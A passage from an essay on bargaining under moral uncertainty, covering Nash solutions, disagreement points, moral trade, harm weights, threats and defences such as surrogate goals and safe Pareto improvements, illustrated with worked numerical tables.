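With exponents, the rule is equivalent to the logarithmic rule from the discussion of risk aversion, which split resources in proportion to credence. The only difference is that the version with exponents applies to gains over the disagreement point. Like the logarithmic rule, the versions with and without exponents both work without a common scale.

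The choice of disagreement point can matter more than the credences. In the next table, the satiable representative keeps her 30 points and does not negotiate. The other two bargain over the remaining 70 points and over how much of the linear view's share to use harmlessly. Each pair lists the value on the linear view, then the value on the suffering-focused view.

| If bargaining fails | Values at the disagreement point | Symmetric solution | Solution with credences as exponents |
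|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses her own share as she likes | 0.50, −1.30 | 0.63, 0 | 0.63, 0 |
| Each gets the worst result available to her | 0, −2.10 | 0.63, 0 | 0.63, 0 |
| Nobody uses the 70 points | 0, 0 | 0.32, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.20 |

In the first two rows, the suffering-focused representative hands over all 20 of her points because failure would be so bad for her that she has almost no bargaining power. In the last row, the linear representative has no fallback. With credences as exponents, she keeps her 50 points, uses them harmlessly and gets nothing in return. The formula alone gives the suffering-focused view anything from 0 to 0.35, so someone who wants bargaining to protect that view has to defend a particular disagreement point.

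### Two accounts of bargaining under moral uncertainty

Philosophers have applied this theory to the moral views between which one person is uncertain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, worked out a formal version using the asymmetric Nash solution. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, described an internal bargain between agents who, like Lloyd's owners, receive shares in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant, later combined the symmetric Nash solution with property rights in what they call Moral Marketplace Theory.

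The two accounts differ most over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no real outcome when imaginary parties fail to agree, so the theorist should pick whichever disagreement point gives sensible advice. Their candidates include a credence-weighted lottery, the worst available result on each view, and doing nothing.

One of their own examples shows how delicate this choice is. Abdullah, who runs a grant programme, is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do. He has four applications.

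| Application | Value if all sentient animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal and the disagreement point is the worst available result on each view. Without the rat experiment, the disagreement point would be 10 and 0, and the Nash solution would be to eradicate the disease, which scores 5 × 9 = 45, while cash scores 0 × 10 = 0. Adding the rat experiment moves the disagreement point to −50 and 0. Cash then scores 60 × 10 = 600 and beats eradication at 65 × 9 = 585. So adding an application that no sensible person would fund changes which one Abdullah should fund under the Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest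 ignoring any option that another option beats on one view and at least matches on the other.

Kaczmarek and colleagues set the disagreement point at the credence-proportional split, because each representative owns her share and can spend it as she likes. In their example, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. If she splits her savings, half goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the two gifts cancel out. Let f, c and m be the fractions she gives to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Her giving is worth 10f − 10c + 3m on the utilitarian view and −10f + 10c + 3m on the anti-natalist one. Splitting the money is worth 0 on both, so the Nash score is the product of the two values above, or 9m² − 100(f − c)². This is highest when m = 1, so Jane should give everything to malaria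 nets, which is worth 3 on each view.

This disagreement point has a clearer rationale than one that a theorist picks for its results. But a theory that gives each view full control of its share also lets that view demand resources in return for not causing harm. In the three-view case, this disagreement point corresponds to the first row of the table, where the suffering-focused representative gives up everything to stop harm that the linear representative was free to cause.

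#### Views with very low credence

Bargaining usually prevents a view with very low credence from taking over, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify an exception. Suppose one view has 99% credence and another has 1%, and they disagree about a single decision. On each view, the preferred option is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If failure to agree would be worth −100 on the first view and 0 on the second, the asymmetric solution selects the 1% view's preferred option with certainty, because failing to agree would be so much worse on the 99% view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the conditions for this.

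The problem can't arise in that form under Moral Marketplace Theory, because the other representative can refuse any deal that is worse for her than the proportional split or lottery. But the symmetric formula divides the gains from a deal without regard to credence. If a deal gives two representatives 8 units of gain to share, each gets 4, even if one represents a view with 1% credence.

The split also depends on how one counts views. Suppose we divide the first view into two identical copies, each with half its credence. Under the symmetric formula, the score is now the square of the first view's gain times the second view's gain, so the first view gets 5.3 units and the second gets 2.7. Under the asymmetric formula, copying makes no difference because the exponents of the copies add up to the original credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the choice between the two formulas as unimportant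 for their purposes, but the asymmetric one is better on this point.

#### Demanding views

A related worry is that moral uncertainty might force people to make enormous sacrifices. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car. He is fairly confident in a common-sense view that permits him either to buy the car or to use the money to save a child's life. He also has some credence in Singer's view that buying the car would be seriously wrong. If he averages across the two views, he must donate all the money, however small his credence in Singer's view, because both views permit donating.

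Under Moral Marketplace Theory, he may instead donate only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on his car. The common-sense representative doesn't mind how he spends her share, so Singer's representative has nothing to offer her.

This compromise is attractive, but the Nash formula doesn't produce it. An indifferent party gains nothing from any deal, so every deal scores zero, and Kaczmarek and colleagues have to stipulate the verdict. The compromise also conflicts with an axiom they cite in support of the formula, which rules out any outcome when another is better for one party and no worse for the rest. Donating everything is better on Singer's view and no worse on the common-sense view. The satiable representative's 29 spare points raise the same difficulty, because she gains nothing by releasing them.

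Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat excessive demands as a form of fanaticism. Their example is a person who is almost certain of common-sense morality but gives up holidays forever because she has a slight credence that taking one is as bad as walking past a drowning child. On their account, her obligations depend on the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is the lottery, she has 1% credence in the demanding view, and the common-sense view actually prefers the holiday, then she should take it with 99% probability.

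#### How much to decide at once

Both accounts also have to specify which decisions the representatives make together. In the earlier example about killing one person or letting two die, a joint bargain that includes a charitable donation can do much better on both views than separate lotteries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on grouping against bargaining, since any grouping smaller than a plan for one's whole life seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Most people could decide about the killing and the donation together, but nobody can decide now on everything she will ever do.

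That is a reasonable answer for one person. But what a civilisation can decide at once depends on its institutions, so changing its legislature could change how it should divide its resources, even if all credences stayed the same.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging in their 2019 draft, but in the published paper, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they call bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

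### Hybrid goods

Harmless projects don't end the competition between the linear and suffering-focused views, because on the suffering-focused view they are worth nothing. A hybrid good, meaning a single use of resources that two views both value highly, would do more. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom. If each group built its own society with half the resources, it might get half of what it wanted, but a single society of blissful and wise beings could give both groups nearly everything.

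Suppose n parties have linear views and equal shares of the resources, and don't care about one another's favourite projects. Alone, each achieves 1/n of its ideal. If they instead devote everything to a use that is worth a fraction v of the ideal on every view, each party's result rises from 1/n to v, or by a factor of n × v.

For two parties, even a perfect hybrid good (v = 1) only doubles the value, and if v is below 0.5, they do better spending separately. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal for 100 different value systems at once, and such a hybrid probably doesn't exist in most cases.

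### Moral public goods

The gain can also be large when v is tiny, if n is enormous. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that few would pay for on their own. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it benefits, including those who paid nothing.

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person could fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, perhaps civilisations of flourishing people. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and simulations of other people hardly at all. Without coordination, everyone makes simulations of themselves. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so the result is a thousand times better by each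 person's own standards.

But each person would prefer everyone else to switch while she keeps her simulations. If she values one galaxy of her own simulations at 1, she values her choices as follows.

| | She makes simulations | She funds the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else funds it | 1 | 0.001 |
| Everyone else funds it | about 1,001 | 1,000 |

Simulations are the better choice for her in both rows, although everyone would be far better off if all chose funding than if all chose simulations. Governments solve this problem today by collecting taxes. In the example, switching from simulations to funding is worthwhile only if more than a thousand people take part, so a small ruling group would have no reason to switch. Forethought therefore tentatively favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund shared goods they vote for.

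Voluntary contracts look less promising, even with very advanced technology, because people might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good and so avoid paying for it. Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that a person's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. Someone who accepts this idea can't expect the others to fund the shared good while she makes simulations. But the idea relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and on there being a great many agents who reason similarly.

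A large group might also coordinate on the wrong good. Forethought considers a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 0.01 if it benefits her nation and 0.0001 if it benefits everyone. Coordinating with a billion fellow nationalists gives her a multiplier of 10 million, while doing so with all 10 billion people gives her only 1 million. People might also unite to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave large parts of space untouched, which Forethought counts as worthless.

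A civilisation hedging between moral views probably can't achieve the thousandfold gain, because only a few views are likely to have substantial credence. With three equally credible linear views, where each view's ideal is worth nothing on the other two, a shared good helps only if it is worth more than a third of the ideal on each view. But malaria nets can be Jane's best choice even though they are worth only 0.3 of the ideal on both her views, because her two favourite causes cancel each other out.

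### Where trade achieves little

Forethought expects little gain from trade between two linear views with different ideals, because the best uses of resources on a linear view are probably few and very specific. Hybrid goods are still possible in principle.

People with similar moral views can find it harder to trade than people with very different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both think that worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and neither values any activity that honours both. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie could probably agree with Claudia on a place of worship in an unspoiled forest, but she has nothing comparable to offer Bob. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences" and suggests that the disagreements left after a civilisation's views have mostly converged could be the hardest to resolve through trade.

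Timing also affects the result. Today many people would exchange a claim on distant galaxies for lifelong comfort, so a group with linear aims could satisfy them with few resources and keep almost all of space. Once everyone is very rich, an offer of comfort will have little value in a trade. Any further wishes people have may also be linear and take far more resources to satisfy.

When trade adds little, how well a view does depends mostly on how much power its supporters had at the start. Forethought makes a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with nearly linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, and everyone were equally rich, altruists would hold about 1% of the resources belonging to people with such preferences. If the correct view were linear and only these altruists supported it, trade would have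 to improve their result about fiftyfold to make the future mostly-great.

If only a few people have power, they might all hold mistaken moral views. Under majority rule, a majority could ban activities that matter greatly to a minority, removing the minority's best options before any bargaining begins. Threats could also make bargaining itself harmful.

### Bargaining between people and within one mind

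Victoria and Paul have a real default, because without a deal he will go on eating meat. Ord observes that moral uncertainty has no such default. This is why philosophers have to choose a disagreement point for bargaining between one person's moral views.

People also have to trust each other. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat, which he could still eat in secret, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway, which he may not know himself. Checks on receipts or a deposit he would forfeit could help with the first problem, but no contract can settle the second. Someone could even start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. The representatives in one person's mind can't deceive each other, because she works out what they would agree to.

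Markets for moral trade have had mixed success. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people used websites to offer vote swaps with voters in other states, and a federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to pair donations intended for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, which Ord attributes to unresolved questions about election law.

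Bargaining within a person can interfere with bargaining between people. Forethought describes a person whose selfish and moral sides reach a Nash bargain over her budget. If each side's satisfaction grows with its spending in the same way, they will divide the budget in fixed proportions, whatever the price of doing good. She would then not shift any money to her moral side even if cooperating with others let that money achieve a thousand times as much. Her internal compromise protects both sides, but it prevents a trade that both might have welcomed.

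Unlike bargains within one uncertain mind, bargains between people also leave out any view that nobody holds. A moral trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. If moral realism is true and the correct view has no supporters, a trade could make things worse by the standards of that view. Ord thinks this is unlikely to happen often, because most people's views are probably somewhere near the truth.

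## When one view counts another's share as a catastrophe

If bargaining fails, each view goes back to directing its own share. This is a safe fallback when no view counts the use of another's share as bad, but many views do. *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, an essay from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that the best possible world on one moral theory might be "overall negative" on another. A civilisation that gives both theories a share would then be spending resources on something that one of them counts as a disaster.

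### Opposed aims

The simplest case is Jane's choice between fertility treatment and contraception, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Procreation. Her utilitarian and anti-natalist representatives would both rather all the money went to malaria nets than have their gifts cancel out, but neither can bring this about alone. In the table, each controls half the money. The first number in each pair is the value on the utilitarian view and the second is the value on the anti-natalist view.

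| | Anti-natalist half to contraception | Anti-natalist half to nets |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian half to fertility treatment | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| Utilitarian half to nets | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

Each representative does better by funding her own cause, whatever the other does, so without a binding agreement they end up at zero. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma because each party does the best she can individually, but together they do worse.

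The nets fully solve Jane's problem only because her credences are equal. Suppose she has 70% credence in the utilitarian view. The proportional split is then worth 4 on that view and −4 on the anti-natalist one, so the utilitarian representative won't trade it for nets, which are worth only 3. The symmetric Nash solution gives about 34% of the money to fertility treatment and 66% to nets, which is worth about 5.4 and −1.4 respectively. Both representatives prefer this deal to the proportional split, but on the anti-natalist view, doing nothing would still have been better.

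The settlement of space could produce a similar clash. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on certain environmentalist or suffering-focused views, settling other star systems might be a catastrophe however people divided them up, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a nature preserve forever. But if a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces, such a preserve would lose most of the possible value. An environmentalist who wants a good deal of wilderness could be content with half the galaxies, but one who thinks that settling any galaxy desecrates it could not, because she wants the others to leave their shares unused.

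A view can even object to projects that consist almost entirely of happy lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the linear view's projects create a million people, of whom 999,000 have a wellbeing of 10 and 1,000 have terrible lives with a wellbeing of −90. On the linear view, the total is 9.9 million, and the suffering reduces it by less than 1%. A suffering-focused view that gives no weight to happiness counts only the 90,000 units of suffering. Critical-level views can object even if nobody suffers. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on such a view.

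### What the harm weight measures

The harm weight of 3 in the three-view case could come from numbers like these. If the same resources, spent on relief, would have prevented 30,000 units of suffering, then each unit of resources given to the linear view does three times as much harm as a unit given to the suffering-focused view does good.

So w depends on facts as well as values. It falls if the linear view's projects become safer, and rises if opportunities to relieve suffering with few resources run out, which seems likely in a rich and peaceful civilisation. In this example, w falls below 0.4 only if the projects cause fewer than 12,000 units of suffering, or about 133 ruined lives in a million instead of 1,000.

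Two views can also each count the other's share as a harm. Suppose view A gets a share x and has a harm weight of a, and view B gets y and has a harm weight of b. The result is better than nothing on view A if x is greater than a × y, and on view B if y is greater than b × x. Both conditions can hold only if a × b is less than 1. With harm weights of 0.5 and 1, a 40/60 split is worth 0.1 on view A and 0.2 on view B. With harm weights of 3 and 0.5, every division leaves at least one view at zero or below, even if some of the resources go unused. Procreation without the nets has harm weights of 1 and 1, which is exactly on the boundary.

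In the three-view case, the linear view doesn't count the suffering-focused view's use of its share as bad, so the product is zero. Some division is therefore always better than nothing on both views. But as w rises, the linear view gets less and less.

### The three-view case below zero

Under the 50/30/20 split, the result on the suffering-focused view is 0.2 − 0.5w, which is negative once w exceeds 0.4. The next table shows this result for several harm weights, and the shares that would raise it to zero if the satiable view kept its 30%.

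| Harm weight (w) | Suffering-focused value under 50/30/20 | Suffering-focused share needed to reach zero | Share left for the linear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | −0.30 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | −1.30 | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| 10 | −4.80 | 63.6% | 6.4% |
| 100 | −49.80 | 69.3% | 0.7% |

With w at 3, giving everything to the linear view would be worth −3 on the suffering-focused view. The split is worth −1.3, which avoids more than half of that loss but is still worse than if nobody had used any of the resources. The split is therefore not a hedge in the strict sense, which requires a tolerable result on every view.

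A view with 20% credence needs 52.5% of all resources just to break even, because all its relief work goes into making up for the linear view's harm. Trimming the satiable view to 1% would let the linear view keep almost 25% instead of 17.5%, but the linear view would still have half the share that its credence suggests.

### Why distance does not help

One response is to move the parties apart, as in Forethought's example of a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and total utilitarians everywhere else. Distance keeps communities from competing for the same places or living beside things they dislike, which is enough for people who care mainly about their own surroundings.

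It does nothing for a view on which suffering is equally bad wherever it occurs. In the three-view case, the harm depends on how much the linear view's followers use, not on where they use it. Suppose the suffering-focused view's followers received the Milky Way and the linear view's followers received the other 20 billion or so accessible galaxies. If w is 3, the suffering-focused followers would count one galaxy's worth of good against about 60 billion galaxies' worth of harm.

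Distance also makes promises harder to check. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines a federation spanning the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Even if the most distant regions sent their representatives as digital signals, they would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and its decisions would take as long to get back. A colony at the edge could break an agreement about suffering for 55 million years before anyone at the centre found out.

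### Banning the most hated uses

A civilisation could instead limit what each view may do with its share. The crudest limit is a cap on the linear view's resource use. If the suffering-focused view kept its 20%, the cap would have to be 6.7% for the outcome to have zero value on that view, leaving 43.3% of all resources unused.

Banning only the worst uses might sacrifice much less. Suppose a tenth of the linear view's projects cause nine-tenths of the harm. If the civilisation bans those projects and moves their resources to the linear view's other projects, w falls from 3 to one third, and the result on the suffering-focused view rises from −1.3 to 0.03.

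In Tomasik's example of such a compromise, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners demand a ban. After a long fight, the legislature lets the company use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. This prevents most of the suffering and preserves the most important uses.

Harm is unlikely to be concentrated in only some of the linear view's projects. The best future on a linear view may consist of copies of a single arrangement, so a ban would affect all of its projects or none, and the next-best arrangement could be worth far less. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of possible moral catastrophes includes a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods, perhaps because people find them unnatural. If the linear view is correct, a ban meant to protect the suffering-focused view could be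 the decisive moral error.

### Harmless substitutes

Bans take less from the other side if it can still get most of what it wanted in some harmless way, as the linear view did in the trade worked out earlier. Tomasik's main example is a dispute between deep ecologists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would eliminate most wildlife habitats to end that suffering. Each side has a 50% chance of winning complete control of the future. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0, so fighting is worth 50 on average to each side.

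Instead, they could agree to remove 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that this arrangement would be worth 60 to each side. It is better than fighting because the first removals help the welfarists while taking away little that the ecologists value.

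The example assumes a lot of flexibility. Tomasik concedes that robot animals would probably suffer somewhat and that not everyone would accept them. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know that his woods contained real predators, even ones he never saw, and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties". Whether a substitute is harmless can also depend on an unsettled question, such as whether simulated animals feel anything.

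Some aims can't be pursued without doing what a rival view considers harmful. The utilitarian wants to fund fertility treatment because it creates a child, and the anti-natalist objects to it for the same reason. They can avoid this conflict by both funding malaria nets instead.

### Vetoes and compensation

A veto would let a view's representative block any use of resources they found abhorrent. Kaczmarek and colleagues let each representative refuse a deal, but not stop the others from spending their own shares.

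With a full veto, the suffering-focused representative could block all the linear view's projects and secure a result of 0.2. She would lift it only in return for compensation. Suppose the linear representative uses y of her 50 points and hands over the rest. The result on the suffering-focused view is then 0.2 + (0.5 − y) − w × y, which is at least 0.2 only if y is at most 0.5/(1 + w).

| Harm weight (w) | Most the linear view can use | Compensation it pays | Suffering-focused view's total |
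|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 points | 0 | 20 points |
| 1 | 25 points | 25 points | 45 points |
| 3 | 12.5 points | 37.5 points | 57.5 points |
| 9 | 5 points | 45 points | 65 points |

The stronger the objection, the more of the civilisation's resources the objector controls. This share rises with the weight a view gives to other people's projects relative to its own, so multiplying all of the view's values by ten would not increase it.

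Among real people, this rewards exaggeration. If the true harm weight is 1, an honest representative who accepts the minimum compensation gets 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2. If she claims it is 9 and the others believe her, she gets 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6. Imaginary representatives can't lie about their harm weights, but the person imagining them still has to estimate those weights, and a mistake can move a large part of her resources.

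Giving several views a veto creates a different problem, because together they can block almost every option. In Procreation, mutual vetoes work well because they rule out fertility treatment and contraception but leave the nets. Without the nets, nothing would be left. If ten views had vetoes and each objected independently to half of all projects, only about one project in a thousand would survive.

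A civilisation could also require the linear view to compensate for the harm it causes, without granting a veto. Bringing the result on the suffering-focused view from −1.3 to zero would then require transferring 32.5 of the linear view's 50 points. Each point transferred raises that result by 0.04, with 0.01 from extra relief and 0.03 from avoided harm. If the linear view instead has the right to use its share freely, the suffering-focused view has to compensate it, as in the earlier trade. The choice between these rules makes a large difference, and credences don't determine which one to adopt.

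Compensation may also be unacceptable in principle. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise, although they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another. MacAskill mentions that someone could believe that buying carbon offsets makes the world better and still think it wrong to buy them. A payment that looks generous may therefore be worth nothing to the people it is meant to compensate.

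### Absolute prohibitions

Some moral views forbid certain things whatever the benefits. Their harm weight, w, is in effect infinite, which defeats most of these remedies. No compensation is enough, since the amount the linear view can use under a veto, 0.5/(1 + w), falls to zero. A ban with exceptions for clear need still permits what the view forbids. With a veto, a view with 0.1% credence could stop projects that every other view supports, which is the kind of fanaticism fixed shares were meant to prevent.

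Harmless substitutes would have to carry no risk. Suppose the linear view's projects gave each life only a one-in-a-billion chance of terrible suffering. Among ten billion lives, the chance of at least one such life would still be about 99.995%. A follower of the prohibition could decide to accept some risk in return for enough good, but then her prohibition would no longer be absolute.

When different people own the shares, a view that only forbids a person to do something herself may be easier to accommodate than one that forbids it to happen at all. Someone who thinks that she must never create a child, for example, need not object when others do. But a person who divides her own resources is responsible for all the shares, so even a purely personal prohibition can extend to every one of them. Jane can't excuse the fertility treatment by saying that the money came from her utilitarian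 share.

### Threats between separate owners

In the cases so far, the harm is a side effect of someone pursuing what they want for its own sake. But once different parties own separate shares, one could threaten to do what another abhors.

Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animal mistreatment, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. In an ordinary moral trade, both parties can agree that the deal and the means of enforcing it make the world no worse. But under a threat, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

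Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values or to stop producing it. MacAskill finds this less worrying, because threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. He adds that the law today offers much less protection against threats to withhold a benefit.

In the three-view case, a representative could gain such leverage by risking very little. Suppose the linear representative threatens to spend one of her 50 points on something that the suffering-focused view counts as 100 times as bad as a unit of its own work is good. Carrying out the threat would lower the result on that view from −1.3 to −2.27. If the suffering-focused representative hands over all 20 of her points and the linear view uses them for its ordinary projects, the result is −2.1, so she would rather give up all her points. The linear representative risks one point to gain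 20, and she doesn't have to carry out the threat if it succeeds.

Forethought also warns that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever carried out.

### How a few executed threats could cancel the gains

Executed threats would be worse. Forethought argues that even a small risk of them could wipe out much of the expected value of a world in which many groups bargain, because on many views bads weigh more than goods. A view may give suffering extra weight, or it may count goods and bads separately and cap the value of goods without setting any meaningful limit on how bad the bads can be. Or some terrible things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them.

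In MacAskill's numerical example, 1% of all resources go to executed threats of the worst kind. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one for the diverted resources and one for the harm. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing, even if everyone uses the other 99% perfectly. More generally, if the share spent on executed threats is t and bads weigh k times as much as goods, the value of the future is 1 − (1 + k) × t.

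| Weight of bads relative to goods (k) | Share that brings the future below 0.5 | Share that brings it below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

MacAskill personally estimated that bads weigh about 4 to 10 times as much as goods. On a linear view with those weights, threats would have to consume about 5% to 10% of everything before an otherwise ideal future stopped being mostly-great. That is a lot of deliberate destruction, but far less than it would take if goods and bads weighed equally.

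The table below gives Forethought's conclusions for different types of view. The middle column assumes that threats that are carried out use up a small but meaningful share of future resources.

| Correct moral view | Prospects with executed threats | Prospects with trade and no such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not much heavier | Mostly-great future likely | Good |
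| Bounded, counted jointly, bads much heavier | Mostly-great future unlikely | Good |
| Bounded, counted separately | Mostly-great future unlikely, and the total is probably zero or negative | Good |
| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain | Poor, unless hybrid goods exist |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Mostly-great future unlikely | Poor, unless hybrid goods exist |

When a bounded view counts goods and bads separately, the outcome depends on its lower limit. If the lower limit is at least as far from zero as the upper one, a large civilisation would probably reach both, for a total of zero at most. If there is no lower limit, the bads would keep adding up after the goods had reached the upper limit. Trade and compromise could then lead to a future worse than extinction.

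These conclusions are conditional. Forethought doesn't estimate how likely executed threats are, and says it hasn't looked into the subject in depth. Little public research exists, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them.

There is also some reason to expect few threats to be carried out, since doing so uses up resources and the person making the threat would rather have the concession. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to a war. But people misjudge each other's resolve, and they have reasons to mislead each other about it. Forethought expects future technology to permit iron-clad contracts, which would help honest traders, but the same technology could let someone bind herself to carry out a threat.

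### Laws, refusals and surrogate goals

Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. The most familiar defence is the law, which already punishes many threats, especially threats of violence, and may release people from contracts they signed under duress. But MacAskill notes that the law usually sets a high threshold. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if the thought of his sadness distresses her.

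It is hard to define a threat more broadly without banning ordinary trade. The linear representative might ask for payment to make her projects harmless. This is a trade if she would otherwise have built the harmful version for its own sake, and extortion if she planned it only to get paid. An outside observer would see the same offer in both cases. Forethought also doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last. Groups that expect to gain from making threats have a reason to oppose it.

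Another defence is to commit never to give in to threats. If everyone believes the commitment, this removes the reason for making them. But someone who doesn't believe it, or who has already bound herself to act, may carry out her threat.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines surrogate goals as a defence against threats for bargaining agents built on large language models. A surrogate goal is an extra aim that someone adopts so that threats will target it instead of what she originally cared about. Suppose Bob came to care as much about saving a worthless painting as about preventing cruelty to animals. Alice could then get the same concessions by threatening the painting, and if bargaining failed, she would burn it and no animal would suffer. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has less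 reason to resist it.

The surrogate goal has to be credible, and Alice may still ignore it and threaten the animals. The paper's version is designed to make the agent respond to both kinds of threat the same way, so Bob will be as easy to extort as before. It is also unclear how a sincere follower of a moral view could come to care about a painting as much as about real suffering, although she might appoint a negotiator who behaved as if she did.

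### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, however the conflict would otherwise have gone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst result comes when both dare. Before playing, the players agree to replace the game with a milder one.

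| Choices | Original game | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the replacement, the players only write down their choices, and a binding agreement determines what they do. If both write "dare", for example, they draw lots to decide whether they collide or both swerve, with a 5/12 chance of collision. For other results, the second player uses an option that she would never have chosen by herself. That option gives 8 to the first player and nothing to her, and the first player then gives her part of the 8.

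Every payoff in the replacement is half the original plus 2.5, so the differences between payoffs are halved and each player should choose as she would have before. Against someone who dares, swerving gains a player 10 in the original game and 5 in the replacement. Against someone who swerves, daring gains her 2 in the original and 1 in the replacement. The players don't have to agree on who would have backed down, because the replacement is at least as good for both whatever they choose.

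In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) explore a related method for AI systems that can condition their decisions on each other's inner workings. The systems can use a renegotiation routine to look for a result that is better for everyone than the default.

The method works only if the parties can make binding joint commitments and will play the new game as they would have played the old one. It also fails in constant-sum games, where one party's gain is always the other's loss. Procreation without the malaria nets is such a game, since the anti-natalist loses whatever the utilitarian gains.

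A safe Pareto improvement would not stop extortion either. In the game that replaces Chicken, a player who would have backed down still backs down, though on better terms. More people might be willing to make threats if failed threats were less destructive. The improvement is also guaranteed only for the parties to the agreement, so a moral view without a representative could still lose.

A civilisation could avoid part of the problem by keeping its resources in common and funding each view's projects from a single budget, so that nobody had private resources to carry out threats. But whoever ran that budget would hold all the power that separate ownership spreads out, and could ruin every view's prospects at once.

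## Plural communities and the errors they share

A civilisation made up of many self-governing communities, each with its own resources and values, doesn't have to trust one authority with the prospects of every moral view. Such communities give each view a place where people can live by it. They also let people see how different ways of living turn out and copy the ones that go well.

Giving each view its own communities divides resources among the views, and this works even if the communities never hear of one another. Suppose the civilisation in the three-view case consists of ten equal communities, of which five live by the linear view, three by the satiable view and two by the suffering-focused view. This is the 50/30/20 split again, worth 0.5, 1 and −1.3 on the three views respectively. The communities improve on that split only if they learn from one another, which requires contact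 and the freedom to change.

### Experiments in living and the framework for utopia

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument from learning in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that because people are fallible and most of what they take for truth is half-truth, there should be "different experiments of living" just as there should be different opinions. In the chapter *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, he adds that people must experiment at their own risk and must not injure others. He thought this variety would be valuable only until people became much better at recognising all sides of the truth.

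Robert Nozick applied a similar idea to whole communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "framework for utopia" is a set of institutions that lets people found communities on any principles and join or leave them freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that communities then compete for members, and those that serve their members well survive or attract imitators. Nozick compared people who try to design the perfect society to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time.

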